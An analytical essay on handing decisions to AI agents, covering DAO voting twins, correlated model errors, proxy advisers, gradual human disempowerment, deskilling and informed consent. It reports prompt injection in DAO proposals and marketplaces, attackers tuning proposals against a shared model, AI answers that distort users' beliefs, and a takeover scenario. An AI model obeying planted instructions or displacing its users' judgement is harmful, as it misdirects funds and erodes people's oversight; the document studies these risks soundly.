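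These scores are respectable, and a twin shouldn't be expected to be more consistent than its human. But much of the accuracy comes from knowing what people in general say. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that Park's agents scored 74% on the same scale with only demographic details such as age and sex. On economic games, in which people make choices about money, the agents scored 66%. Deciding how to spend a DAO's treasury seems closer to one of those games than to an opinion survey.

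A voting agent also has to recognise how its user's views differ from other members' views. Suppose 80 of 100 members favour a proposal and 20 oppose it. If all their twins vote yes, the twins are right about 80% of the members, but the vote becomes unanimous and all the errors fall on the minority. If the same 20 people were in the minority on every proposal, the twins would still be 80% accurate, but the votes cast for those 20 people would never reflect their views.

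*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) measures this ability by checking, for each question, whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. Twins built from detailed personal information did better than simpler personas, which reached a correlation of only 0.145, but their correlation was still modest, about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. Park's group had reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. A twin can score high on that measure just by rating popular statements higher than unpopular ones.

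More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) cites the weak match between twins and people as evidence that extra personal context is not enough by itself, and tries to identify which past answers are relevant to each new question. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of personality from people's writing and found that many models stayed close to the population average or to their built-in expectations. GPT-4 did best, though only for some traits. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) warns that a persona's answers can sound personal without matching the individual's. A member who reads her agent's explanation of a vote may therefore recognise her own style and assume that the choice is one she would have made.

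Some developers don't try to match an individual's preferences. *DAO-AI* (2025) evaluates its voting agent by how often it sides with the majority, weighted by tokens or by voters, and compares it with a typical human voter. An agent that always guessed the winning side would get a perfect score, even though it would be useless to anyone in the minority.

### When should the agent ask?

Buterin's safeguard is that the agent asks the user when it is unsure and the question is important. Results from Wu and colleagues suggest how often it might have to ask. If their system decides all of 1,000 requests, it gets about 149 wrong. If it decides only the 259 it is most confident about, its accuracy rises to 94.4%, with about 15 wrong, but it has to ask the user about the other 741. That is too many for someone who stopped reading prompts after the first dozen.

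The test was also easier than real life. It used only the decisions in which people had chosen "always share" or "never share". This left out more than half of all answers, in which people had asked the assistant to check with them next time. Those answers presumably include most of the cases where people were unsure. The system did worst on sensitive information. It was right about payment details 59% of the time, and most of its errors were refusals to share details that people would have shared. For one user whose choices varied a lot from one subject to another, it was right 49% of the time.

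*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tried a similar arrangement with people who answer surveys for pay. Each person's AI twin answered a question when its confidence was above 75% and otherwise passed it to the person. The twins answered 51.1% of questions, and their answers differed from the person's own by an average of about one point on a seven-point scale. That is quite good for a survey. In a yes-or-no vote, an error of that size matters little for someone with strong views, but it can reverse the vote of someone near the middle.

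Asking only about important questions would cut the interruptions a great deal, but the agent then has to judge importance. It could compare costs. If a wrong vote would do harm *K*, the chance of a wrong vote is *π* and the interruption costs *a*, the agent should ask whenever

*πK* > *a*.

Under this rule, even a 3% doubt could be enough for the agent to ask the member before voting to give $24 million to strangers. An agent that asked only when it was unsure would vote without asking. *K* is hard to choose, though. If it is the harm to the member herself, multiplied by the chance that her vote decides the result, it may come to a cent, as it did for the small token holder earlier. An agent that protected her attention would then never ask her anything. The agent therefore has to count the harm to the whole DAO, and so it will interrupt her more often than her own interest justifies.

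### Agents that other people can sway

People who write proposals will learn what persuades the agents. Buterin earlier called it a "bad idea" to let AI allocate money. He predicted that people would hide instructions to hand over all the funds "in as many places as they can", according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”*. His later plan spreads the decision over many personal agents, but all of them would read the same proposal.

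Sellers may not need hidden instructions to influence a shopping agent. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had agents choose products in a mock online shop and varied the layout, prices, ratings and labels. A product's position on the page strongly affected whether an agent bought it, and the positions that sold best differed between models. Agents were less likely to buy products marked as sponsored and more likely to buy those the shop had endorsed. Small changes to a product's description, written to appeal to the agents, could noticeably increase the seller's share of sales.

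In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with sellers' agents. Every model they tested tended to accept the first offer it received, which gave a quick response a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer. Some models also followed planted instructions and sent payments to dishonest sellers, while others did not.

Both experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones resist hidden instructions far better, as the attacks on Claude models in auto mode showed. A preference for the first offer is a different weakness, because the text contains no attack to detect. Neither experiment has shown that agents would favour the first argument in a DAO's forum. But a bad vote is harder to undo than a bad purchase, because a member can't take it back once the DAO has paid out the money.

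Agents also have an advantage over human voters because they can read a proposal's code, which few members would check themselves. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* cites work on AI systems that flag proposals whose code doesn't match their description.

### When a thousand delegates share a model

Suppose 1,000 people read a harmful proposal carelessly, and each has a 20% chance of being fooled, independently of the others. About 200 will support it, give or take a couple of dozen, and the chance of a majority doing so is practically zero. Now suppose 1,000 agents run on one model, which also has a 20% chance of being fooled. If they all read the proposal the same way, there is a 20% chance that all 1,000 support it. The average voter is no more likely to be fooled than before, but the DAO can no longer rely on other voters to outvote the ones who are.

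Real agents would fall somewhere in between, because they would have different information about their users. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of *ρ*, the result of a vote by *n* agents is as variable as one by

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent voters. With a correlation of 0.3, a thousand agents are worth about three independent voters. Even with a correlation of 0.05, they are worth only about 20.

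Giving each agent personal information about its member helps most when members want different things. It helps much less when the model misunderstands the code, because every agent then starts from the same mistake. An attacker can also run the popular model privately and rewrite a proposal until the model approves it, which would not be possible with a thousand strangers.

The comparison slightly overstates how independent careless people's mistakes are. Those who approve by reflex will all approve the same bad proposals, and they also tend to read the same misleading summary. In most DAOs, though, careless members don't vote, so an agent that votes for all of them can turn an attack with few votes behind it into a landslide win.

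One reply is that members can choose different models, which make different mistakes. The shopping agents did favor different positions on the page. If members divide equally among five models, each with an independent 20% chance of being fooled, most votes will be wrong only if at least three models are fooled, which happens about 6% of the time. But if 60% of members use the same model, its votes decide the result and the risk is 20% again, however many other models are available.

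Different models' errors are also unlikely to be independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared many language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A choice of models would therefore reduce the danger less than the arithmetic suggests. Members would also have to use that choice, and Cardano's holders hardly ever switched representatives.

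A DAO could instead limit the total share of votes that AI agents may cast. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) includes such a limit in its formal model and says that no current DAO enforces one. The limit would be hard to enforce, because a wallet doesn't show whether a person or a program is using it. Buterin's secret ballot would protect members from bribery, but outsiders would find it harder to see that one model's users had all voted alike.

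### What happened when funds followed proxy advisers

Large investors have faced a similar problem for decades. A fund that owns shares in thousands of companies can vote at each one's annual meeting, usually on several matters. Like a DAO member with few tokens, it gains little from studying every matter. In 2003 America's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required mutual funds to disclose their votes and investment advisers to have policies for voting in their clients' interests. The next year, SEC staff suggested in letters that an adviser with a conflict of interest could protect itself by following the recommendations of an independent firm, known as a proxy adviser. The staff withdrew the letters in 2018, but by then many funds were relying on two proxy advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis.

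Iliev and Lowry (2015) found in *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?* that more than a quarter of mutual funds followed ISS's voting advice almost entirely. Funds with more to gain from doing their own research were more likely to depart from it, much as the theory of rational ignorance predicts.

A fund that votes as ISS recommends may have followed the advice or reached the same view on its own. *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Shen, 2016) separates the two by using a cutoff in ISS's reviews. ISS examined executives' pay more closely at companies whose share returns fell below the cutoff, so companies just below it were more likely to get a negative recommendation than nearly identical companies just above it. Comparing these companies showed that a negative recommendation reduced shareholders' support by about 25 percentage points. One firm's mistake could therefore move a large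 part of the vote at once, even without AI.

In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, would stop using proxy advisers for its American votes. Instead, an in-house AI tool called Proxy IQ would analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and make recommendations to its portfolio managers. Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser, had already said that it would stop issuing its standard recommendations in 2027 and help clients apply their own policies.

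JPMorgan's move makes its votes less dependent on the errors of ISS and Glass Lewis, and if other fund managers build tools that differ from one another, shareholders' mistakes should cancel out more often. But an investor who disagrees with JPMorgan is no better represented than before, because Proxy IQ serves JPMorgan's judgement of its clients' interests, whereas Buterin's agent would try to vote as each member wished. The portfolio managers still make the final decisions, but they have thousands of meetings to cover and may follow the tool as closely as other funds followed ISS. If several firms build their tools on the same language model, they could also share its errors. Companies can read and dispute the voting guidelines that fund managers publish, but those guidelines would not show a flaw in the model.

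## Does unnoticed delegation add up to a loss of human control?

If JPMorgan's portfolio managers come to follow Proxy IQ without checking it, a computer program will in effect vote at thousands of companies, although nobody decided it should. That may be harmless, but some researchers worry about what happens when similar changes spread through business, government and private life.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state in this way, without any AI system seizing power. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made an earlier version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019), which described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure. For example, it is easier to measure an approval rate than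 whether anyone read the requests.

In terms of delegation, the argument has four premises:

1. Each hand-over makes sense to the people involved, because the AI does the task better or more cheaply.
2. Competition punishes those who keep checking.
3. People lose the skill and information they would need to check.
4. Companies and governments stop depending on human work and cooperation, so they have less reason to serve people.

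If all four are true, people could lose control without any single decision marking the loss, so there would be no obvious moment to object. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that evidence for one step in such a pathway does not necessarily support the others.

The premise that delegating a single decision often makes sense is easy to accept. Skitka's students did better overall with an unreliable aid than without it, and Anthropic's auto mode stopped many more dangerous commands than people did. The other premises need more argument.

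### Does competition punish checking?

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose business to those that give AI systems more control. They expect countries to face the same pressure, since a state that relies on people for defence or economic planning may fall behind one that doesn't.

Whether checking puts a company at a disadvantage depends on who pays for mistakes. Suppose a share *p* of decisions is wrong, a check costs *a* and catches a share *d* of errors, and each error does harm *K*, of which the company bears a share *s*. Checking pays for the company only if

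*pdsK* > *a*.

Suppose 1% of decisions are wrong, a $3 check catches 80% of errors, and each error does $1,000 of harm, of which the company bears $200. On average, a check prevents $8 of harm but saves the company only $1.60, so the company loses $1.40 per check. If the law made it pay for all the harm, it would gain $5 per check.

Competition therefore threatens checks that mainly protect people outside the company. Cigna's denials are an example, since the company saved the cost of a proper review and patients bore the consequences of any mistakes. By contrast, the engineer at Gusto who switches off auto mode when he works on live systems is protecting his own company.

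Making companies liable for harm could correct this within one country. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and that countries with strict rules may fall behind others. The researchers expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

Checking can also stop being worth the effort because the AI has improved so much that *p* is tiny. That is often a good reason to stop, provided people can start checking again if the AI gets worse.

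### Do people lose the skill to check?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a reason why people might not be able to take over from a machine. When the machine does most of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation. The operator then has to take over when something unusual happens, which is when skill is most needed. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who supervise agents spend less time looking for evidence and weighing alternatives, and so get worse at judging what the agents do.

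The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but they used it only on certain days, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI before and after the doctors started using it.

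In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without AI. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more people. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

Loss of skill is only one possible explanation. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Even with the AI on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. Something that affected all examinations in the second period, such as workload, would explain both results. The average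 number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed.

Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who doubted that doctors with more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. He suggested they might have changed their habits instead.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), offers some support for this. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least five millimetres.

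| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have been temporary, because those doctors were still using AI on other days. The trials also measured different outcomes, and the Norwegian one would not have detected a decline in finding very small growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

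These results are fairly reassuring about doctors who learned to work without AI, but they are much weaker evidence about people who never do, since all the Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. Mitchell and colleagues worry about beginners who use agents from the start and never become expert enough to oversee them. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may stop learning a skill, and employers may stop teaching it, as soon as they expect AI to replace it. The skill could then disappear before AI was good enough to replace it.

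Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that agents act, while search engines only return results for a person to judge, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. They may be right, but much of their evidence that agents are weakening people's judgement comes from users' self-reports.

### What people hand over in conversation

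People also ask AI what to believe and how to live. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful forms of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Since a transcript seldom reveals someone's values, they mostly measured the potential for these outcomes. They looked for three patterns:

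- **Reality distortion:** the AI could give the user false beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong.
- **Action distortion:** the user lets the AI make choices that depend on her values, such as what to write to a partner.

An AI model rated each pattern from none to severe. In tests, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

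Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. When moderate cases are included, action distortion was the most common, with 13,172 conversations, a little under 1%. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

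In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that someone had actually acted against their values, for example, by sending a message the AI had written and regretting it. But ratings stayed above average when someone had adopted a false belief. People with a false belief, unlike those who regret a message, usually don't know that something went wrong.

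Developers use people's ratings to train AI, and Mitchell and colleagues fear a loop in which tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training rewards the AI for producing more of it, and people then check even less. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this idea with a preference model, a program that scores answers during training. On made-up prompts designed to provoke disempowering answers, choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change the share that were disempowering.

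The study is weak evidence for a loss of control across society. It covers one product and looks at each conversation in isolation. The patterns became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different users were giving ratings. Many of these people asked outright to be told what to do, which is not silent delegation. One of the paper's hypothetical examples is closer to silent delegation, in which someone who values a forest but is short of time has an AI write her public comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment fails to reflect her view.

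### Would institutions stop needing people?

Kulveit and colleagues' most distinctive premise is about institutions. People influence companies and governments openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but the researchers think the fact that these institutions depend on people may matter more. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and companies need workers and customers. A government that treats people too badly risks losing their cooperation. Soldiers, for example, can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did most of the work and taxes on its profits provided most government revenue, governments would have less reason to keep their citizens healthy, educated or content.

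Their main historical evidence is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens. Such states can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and people who pay no tax have less reason to get involved in politics. But oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so existing institutions matter a great deal.

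Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) offer a small-scale comparison. They can operate with very few voters, and the teams at Jupiter and Scroll could suspend voting. But DAO members can sell their tokens and leave much more easily than citizens can leave a country.

Economies still depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues report that workers have received about 60% of America's national income for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. The premise is therefore a prediction about much more capable AI, and evidence about today's institutions can't confirm it.

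### The case for delegating

Delegation is also how modern societies work. Kulveit and colleagues themselves give the example of a cup of coffee, which depends on farmers, shippers and baristas, most of whom the customer never meets. She couldn't check their work, and she doesn't need to, because they earn their living by giving her what she wants. Patients rely on doctors, and citizens rely on officials to apply laws that few people have read. People in cities long ago gave up the control that a self-sufficient farmer has, and hardly any of them want it back.

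People don't miss most of the choices they give up. Sharma and colleagues say that someone who uses GPS has not lost power just because she can no longer navigate by the stars. Delegating small decisions can even give people more control over large ones. If the woman with the agents let software handle 280 of her 300 requests, she could spend 15 minutes on each of the other 20 in the same five hours.

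Owners and voters can also take back power they have delegated. Shareholders who seldom vote can still dismiss a board, and voters who ignore most laws can still remove a government over one of them. At Uniswap, a16z took back votes it had delegated. Delegates who know this can happen have a reason to behave well even when nobody is checking their work.

These points refute any claim that delegation is harmful in itself. They are weaker against Kulveit and colleagues' argument that AI could remove the conditions that make delegation safe. The barista needs customers, the official needs a salary, and both have to live in the society they serve. An AI system that replaced them might not depend on society in these ways. Voters also depend on officials and police to carry out the result when they vote a government out.

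Owners may not be safe either. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. But that power went to other people, and many of the landowners stayed rich. Kulveit and colleagues would not regard wealth as enough, because people could live comfortably and still have no say in society's direction. In their worst case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

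### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues leave out how people would respond to these changes. He accuses them of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He says that in their account, each change reinforces the next and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas history has many more reversals. He cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people may decide not to walk through.

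Jedlička also stresses that people act on what they believe is happening. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the belief that AI is about to take control could set off political conflict well before any AI could do so. He calls a break set off this way a "social singularity".

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They ask whether people would notice the problem and work together to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily". People might use the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from AI would spend some of their growing wealth on influencing the state and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. They also don't think a better-behaved institution can safely make up for a worse one. If the government supported everyone whose job AI had taken, people would rely for their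 income on a government that no longer depended on their taxes.

They also write that people can still intervene, so the charge of determinism is partly unfair. But neither they nor Jedlička show whether the pressures the paper describes are stronger than people's resistance would be. The disagreement is largely about timing, because people have to react while their work and votes still give them leverage.

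DAO members have fought back at least twice, against Binance at Uniswap and against blockful at Arbitrum, but both times in response to a public event. Jedlička's objection is therefore strong for mass unemployment, which would be just as visible, but weaker for silent delegation, because nobody announces that a manager has stopped reading what she signs.

### Which delegations can people take back?

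Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic way to regain it. To judge whether a delegation is harmless, it therefore helps to ask whether people can reverse it, how hard that would be, and who would notice that they should.

A user can leave auto mode by changing a setting. A company that has dismissed its claims reviewers can switch off the software just as quickly, but it then has to find and train new reviewers, which may take years. Meanwhile, its competitors continue to process claims cheaply. Reversal becomes harder as people retire and records are kept only in a form that software can use, even if the contract lets the company cancel at any time.

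On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described an extreme case in which people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees". He said people would then have no alternative workforce, and the system they had created would be powerful enough to stop them. Over time they would become unable to undo the change, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose it, and most of those would be AI systems.

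It may be harder to notice that a delegation needs reversing than to pay for reversing it. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, the amount of money it spends unsupervised and the complexity of new laws. These figures would show how much people had delegated, but harmless delegation would raise them too. Measuring how well people do without the AI would be more informative. The decline among the Polish doctors came to light because their centres switched the AI off on some days. A hospital that used it every day would have had no recent unassisted examinations to compare, and its doctors could have got worse without anyone knowing.

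## What makes consent meaningful when most decisions are delegated?

People may never have agreed to a delegation, even one they can easily reverse. Medicine has an unusually well-developed account of agreement, because doctors generally need a patient's consent before they treat her. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) lists the elements that most writers recognise: a competent patient receives the relevant information, understands it and consents voluntarily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a doctor generally may not carry out a substantial intervention that a capable patient no longer wants, even if she agreed to it repeatedly. By that standard, the three hundred approvals that the woman with the agents gave yesterday don't commit her to anything today.

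Competence is the ability to do a particular task, so a person may be competent to decide one thing and not another. Faden and Beauchamp mention patients who can understand a simple, low-risk procedure but not a complicated, dangerous one. Similarly, someone who can't judge a shell command may be competent to decide whether software should run commands on a copy of her files.

### Giving permission and going along

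Faden and Beauchamp argue that "informed consent" has two meanings. One is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally gives permission for a proposal they substantially understand, without being controlled by others. The other is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the right form.

Authorisation and legally valid consent can occur separately. In one of their examples, 19-year-old Carol decides after long thought to give a kidney to her injured twin, but her state doesn't let people consent to surgery until they are 21. She has authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. The reverse could happen under a North Carolina law they cite, which treated a signed form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient had not.

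Authorising something is also more than going along with it. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal has not given permission for it. To authorise an act, a person uses her own right to decide to give someone else the right to act, and accepts some responsibility for the result. She has to understand that she is doing this and intend to do it. The woman's two-hundredth click satisfied the software's rule, but she meant only to get rid of the box. (Faden and Beauchamp keep the term "informed consent" for medicine and research, though they grant that the idea could extend to hiring an agent.)

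One way to judge consent rules is by whether, other things being equal, they produce more real authorisations, reject fewer of them and accept fewer empty ones. A prompt before every command does badly if users approve by reflex, because it records hundreds of empty consents. One careful decision about what an agent may do could be better, even though the software would ask for consent far less often.

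*The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) challenges authorisation as the standard for consent in clinical research and proposes a model based on fair transactions instead. On such a view, a careless click might still count as consent if the company had explained itself honestly and asked for nothing unreasonable. That puts more of the burden on whoever asks for consent, which is attractive when the other person has no time. But it explains why the company did nothing wrong better than it explains how the user decided anything.

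### The cost of reading every privacy notice

Websites have long relied on consent that hardly anyone has time to give properly. McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how long Americans would need to read the privacy notice of every site they visited. The median notice on 75 popular sites had 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes at 250 words a minute. From data on browsing in March 2008, they estimated that an average user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading each notice once would therefore take

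1,462 × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year.

Reading the notices in full would take 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent about 72 minutes a day online. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours a year, which doesn't match its calculation.) Skimming would still take 154 hours a year, based on a test in which people searched a notice for the answer to one basic question.

The number of sites is the least certain part of the estimate. McDonald and Cranor had only weekly and monthly counts, so they assumed that people return to familiar sites from month to month at about the same rate as from week to week. In a small study they cite, people visited an average of 390 sites each over about 105 days. At a constant pace that would be about 1,360 a year, but people probably find fewer new sites over time. The estimate also leaves out time spent comparing several sites' notices before choosing one,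 which might double the total. Even a quarter of their estimate would be 61 hours, or about a week and a half of full-time work.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove thinks the problem is more fundamental than reading time. Privacy law mostly gives people rights and leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits of sharing their data, and Solove points out that their consent then makes almost any use of the data legitimate. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he argues that such consent is often not meaningful and that it makes more sense to assess the costs and benefits cumulatively.

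For example, the woman's agents might give a courier her address, a kennel the dates of her holiday and an insurer a list of her jewellery. She could read each request and sensibly approve it, but the answers together would be very useful to a burglar. Public Citizen's *Dan Solove takes on the privacy paradox* summarises Solove's later argument that even perfectly rational people will fail to manage their privacy well, because the task never ends and "does not scale".

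The law could decide for people, but Solove objects that this denies them a choice even more directly. In *Murky Consent* (2023), he proposes that the law treat most privacy consent as largely fictional and let it authorise only a weak, restricted use of data, with firm limits on what companies may do. The same approach would suit AI agents. A user who dismissed a notice about a new default may have agreed to let an agent tidy her files, but she has hardly agreed to let it sell her car.

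### Agreeing to an arrangement

People can also consent once to how later decisions will be made. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient may authorise her doctor broadly or narrowly, and that in unusual cases she may let the doctor make every treatment decision. She has then given informed consent even though she takes no part in the later choices, but a great deal depends on that one decision.

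Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998), in *Second-Order Decisions*, examine choices of this kind, which people make in order to avoid or simplify later ones. As a rough generalisation, they write, rational people try to minimise the combined cost of making decisions and making mistakes. If a strategy takes *B* minutes to set up and *b* minutes at each of *n* decisions, and a share *e* of decisions goes wrong at a cost of *K* minutes each, the expected total is

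*B* + *n*(*b* + *eK*).

Suppose the woman can either read each request, which takes a minute and lets 0.5% of them go wrong, or spend 45 minutes writing a rule that needs no further attention but lets 1% go wrong. If each mistake uses up an hour of her time, handling 300 requests takes 390 minutes by reading and 225 with the rule. Handling ten takes 13 minutes by reading and 51 with the rule. The rule starts to save time after about 64 requests. But if each mistake uses up 200 minutes or more, the rule never saves time, because the extra mistakes take at least as much time as the reading it avoids.

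Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit sort strategies by how much work they require beforehand and at the moment of choice.

| Strategy | Work beforehand | Work at the moment of choice | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, presumptions and routines | Usually a lot | Little | Many similar decisions, or a need to plan |
| Small, reversible steps | Little | Little | Consequences that are hard to foresee |
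| Picking at random | Little | Little | Options that seem about equally good |
| Delegation | Little, if a good delegate is easy to find | A lot, but for the delegate | A trustworthy delegate who is better placed to decide |

A rule settles nearly everything in advance, like a former smoker's ban on even one cigarette. A routine does the same for everyday acts, such as always locking the office door. Under a presumption, a person follows a default unless a good reason against it turns up, which is easy to confuse with following a rule that has an exception. For example, a user might tell an agent to "renew my insurance unless the price has risen by more than a tenth". An agent that treats this as a rule with an exception must find out the price before renewing, while one that treats it as a presumption may renew without knowing the price and needs to stop only if it learns of a large rise.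 The user could easily mean it as a rule when the agent treats it as a presumption.

Small steps let people learn as they go. The paper cites computer experiments by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, in which participants tried to solve the problems of an imaginary region. Most eventually caused disasters, and the successful ones took small, reversible steps. But small steps can also add up to something a person would have refused at the start, as with cigarettes. Giving an agent one more task each week carries the same risk, and setting a limit in advance would help.

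Picking means choosing without a reason, as a busy shopper does among similar cereals. An agent that picks one of two equally good trains takes nothing important from its user. Delegation needs more care, because the delegate may make mistakes or waste time. People who delegate can keep control by treating the delegate as an adviser, or by keeping the power to overrule or dismiss the delegate. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit warn that finding a suitable delegate may take so much effort that delegating isn't worthwhile.

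They also observe that people who put off a decision are in a sense delegating it to their future selves. This can be wise when people expect to know more or be under less pressure later. When the woman told her agents to ask before every step, she left three hundred decisions for herself at lunchtime, when she would have less time and know no more about most of them.

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit say that people seldom choose these strategies deliberately, and that this is often fortunate because deliberating about them would also be a burden. That seems right for a habit like locking a door, but it is less reassuring when a habit gives someone else power, because authorisation in Faden and Beauchamp's sense has to be intentional.

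### One household agent, three decisions

Suppose the woman stops approving individual steps and sets up a single household agent. She spends an evening telling it what she wants: cheap home insurance, a school where her daughter will be happy, and low charges from the family's housing co-operative. In March the agent switches her insurance to a cheaper company. It compares four schools, chooses one and sends off the forms. It also casts her co-operative vote in favour of selling the shared garden to a developer.

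Some philosophers regard a well-chosen delegation as an exercise of autonomy. Gerald Dworkin describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's own desires and to accept them or try to change them. On this account, a person who decides after reflection to follow someone else's judgement can still be autonomous. In his later work on choosing not to choose, Sunstein adds that forcing people to decide when they would rather not can itself be paternalistic.

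The insurance raises no difficulty on this view, since she wanted a cheap policy and had better uses for her time. Her consent to the vote may be meaningful too, because she told the agent to keep charges low. The school is a harder case because an agent can't look up whether a child will be happy somewhere, so it probably relied on exam results, distance and reviews. If the woman didn't know that, she had little basis for trusting it with the choice. Her approval also means less if the agent has influenced her. An agent that selects her news and email could gradually change what she thinks makes a good school, and she would then sincerely approve of its choice.

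Philip Pettit's theory of freedom puts more weight on who could interfere in a person's life, even if they never do. Democratic Audit's *Taking democracy seriously demands that we identify and address the danger of oligarchy* (2014) explains that Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner contrast a free person with a slave, who lives under someone else's power to interfere at will. Even a kind master has that power, so Pettit wants people to be able to contest the power that others have over them.

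On this view, neither her evening of instructions nor a run of good results is enough. The company behind the agent could start to favour insurers that pay it a commission. If she can't see why the agent chose a policy, cancel the policy or move to another agent, the company has power over her even if it never abuses that power. The insurance decision is the easiest of the three to correct, because she can switch next year. She needs to know about the school before places elsewhere fill up, and about the vote before it closes, because the developer won't give the garden back.

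But contesting decisions takes attention, and she has little to spare. In the republican tradition that Pettit draws on, citizens must maintain eternal vigilance, which for her could be as exhausting as three hundred prompts. But others can do some of the watching. A consumer group could test the agent on behalf of all its users, and a neighbour could challenge the sale of the garden. This protects her only if they can find out what the agent is doing and can stop it.

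Others think people should make certain choices themselves because part of the value of those choices lies in making them. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit write that people often think it important to face a decision themselves, even when another method would produce a better outcome. For example, they consider it an abdication of responsibility for a parent to leave a child's problems with alcohol to the other parent, however capable the other parent is.

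Few people would say this about renewing insurance. But choosing a school is part of bringing up a child, and the daughter may care that her mother visited it and asked her opinion. The agent could still draw up a shortlist. The vote is harder to defend, because a vote ought to express what a member thinks about the garden. The woman never thought about it, and if she had, she might have remembered that her children play there.

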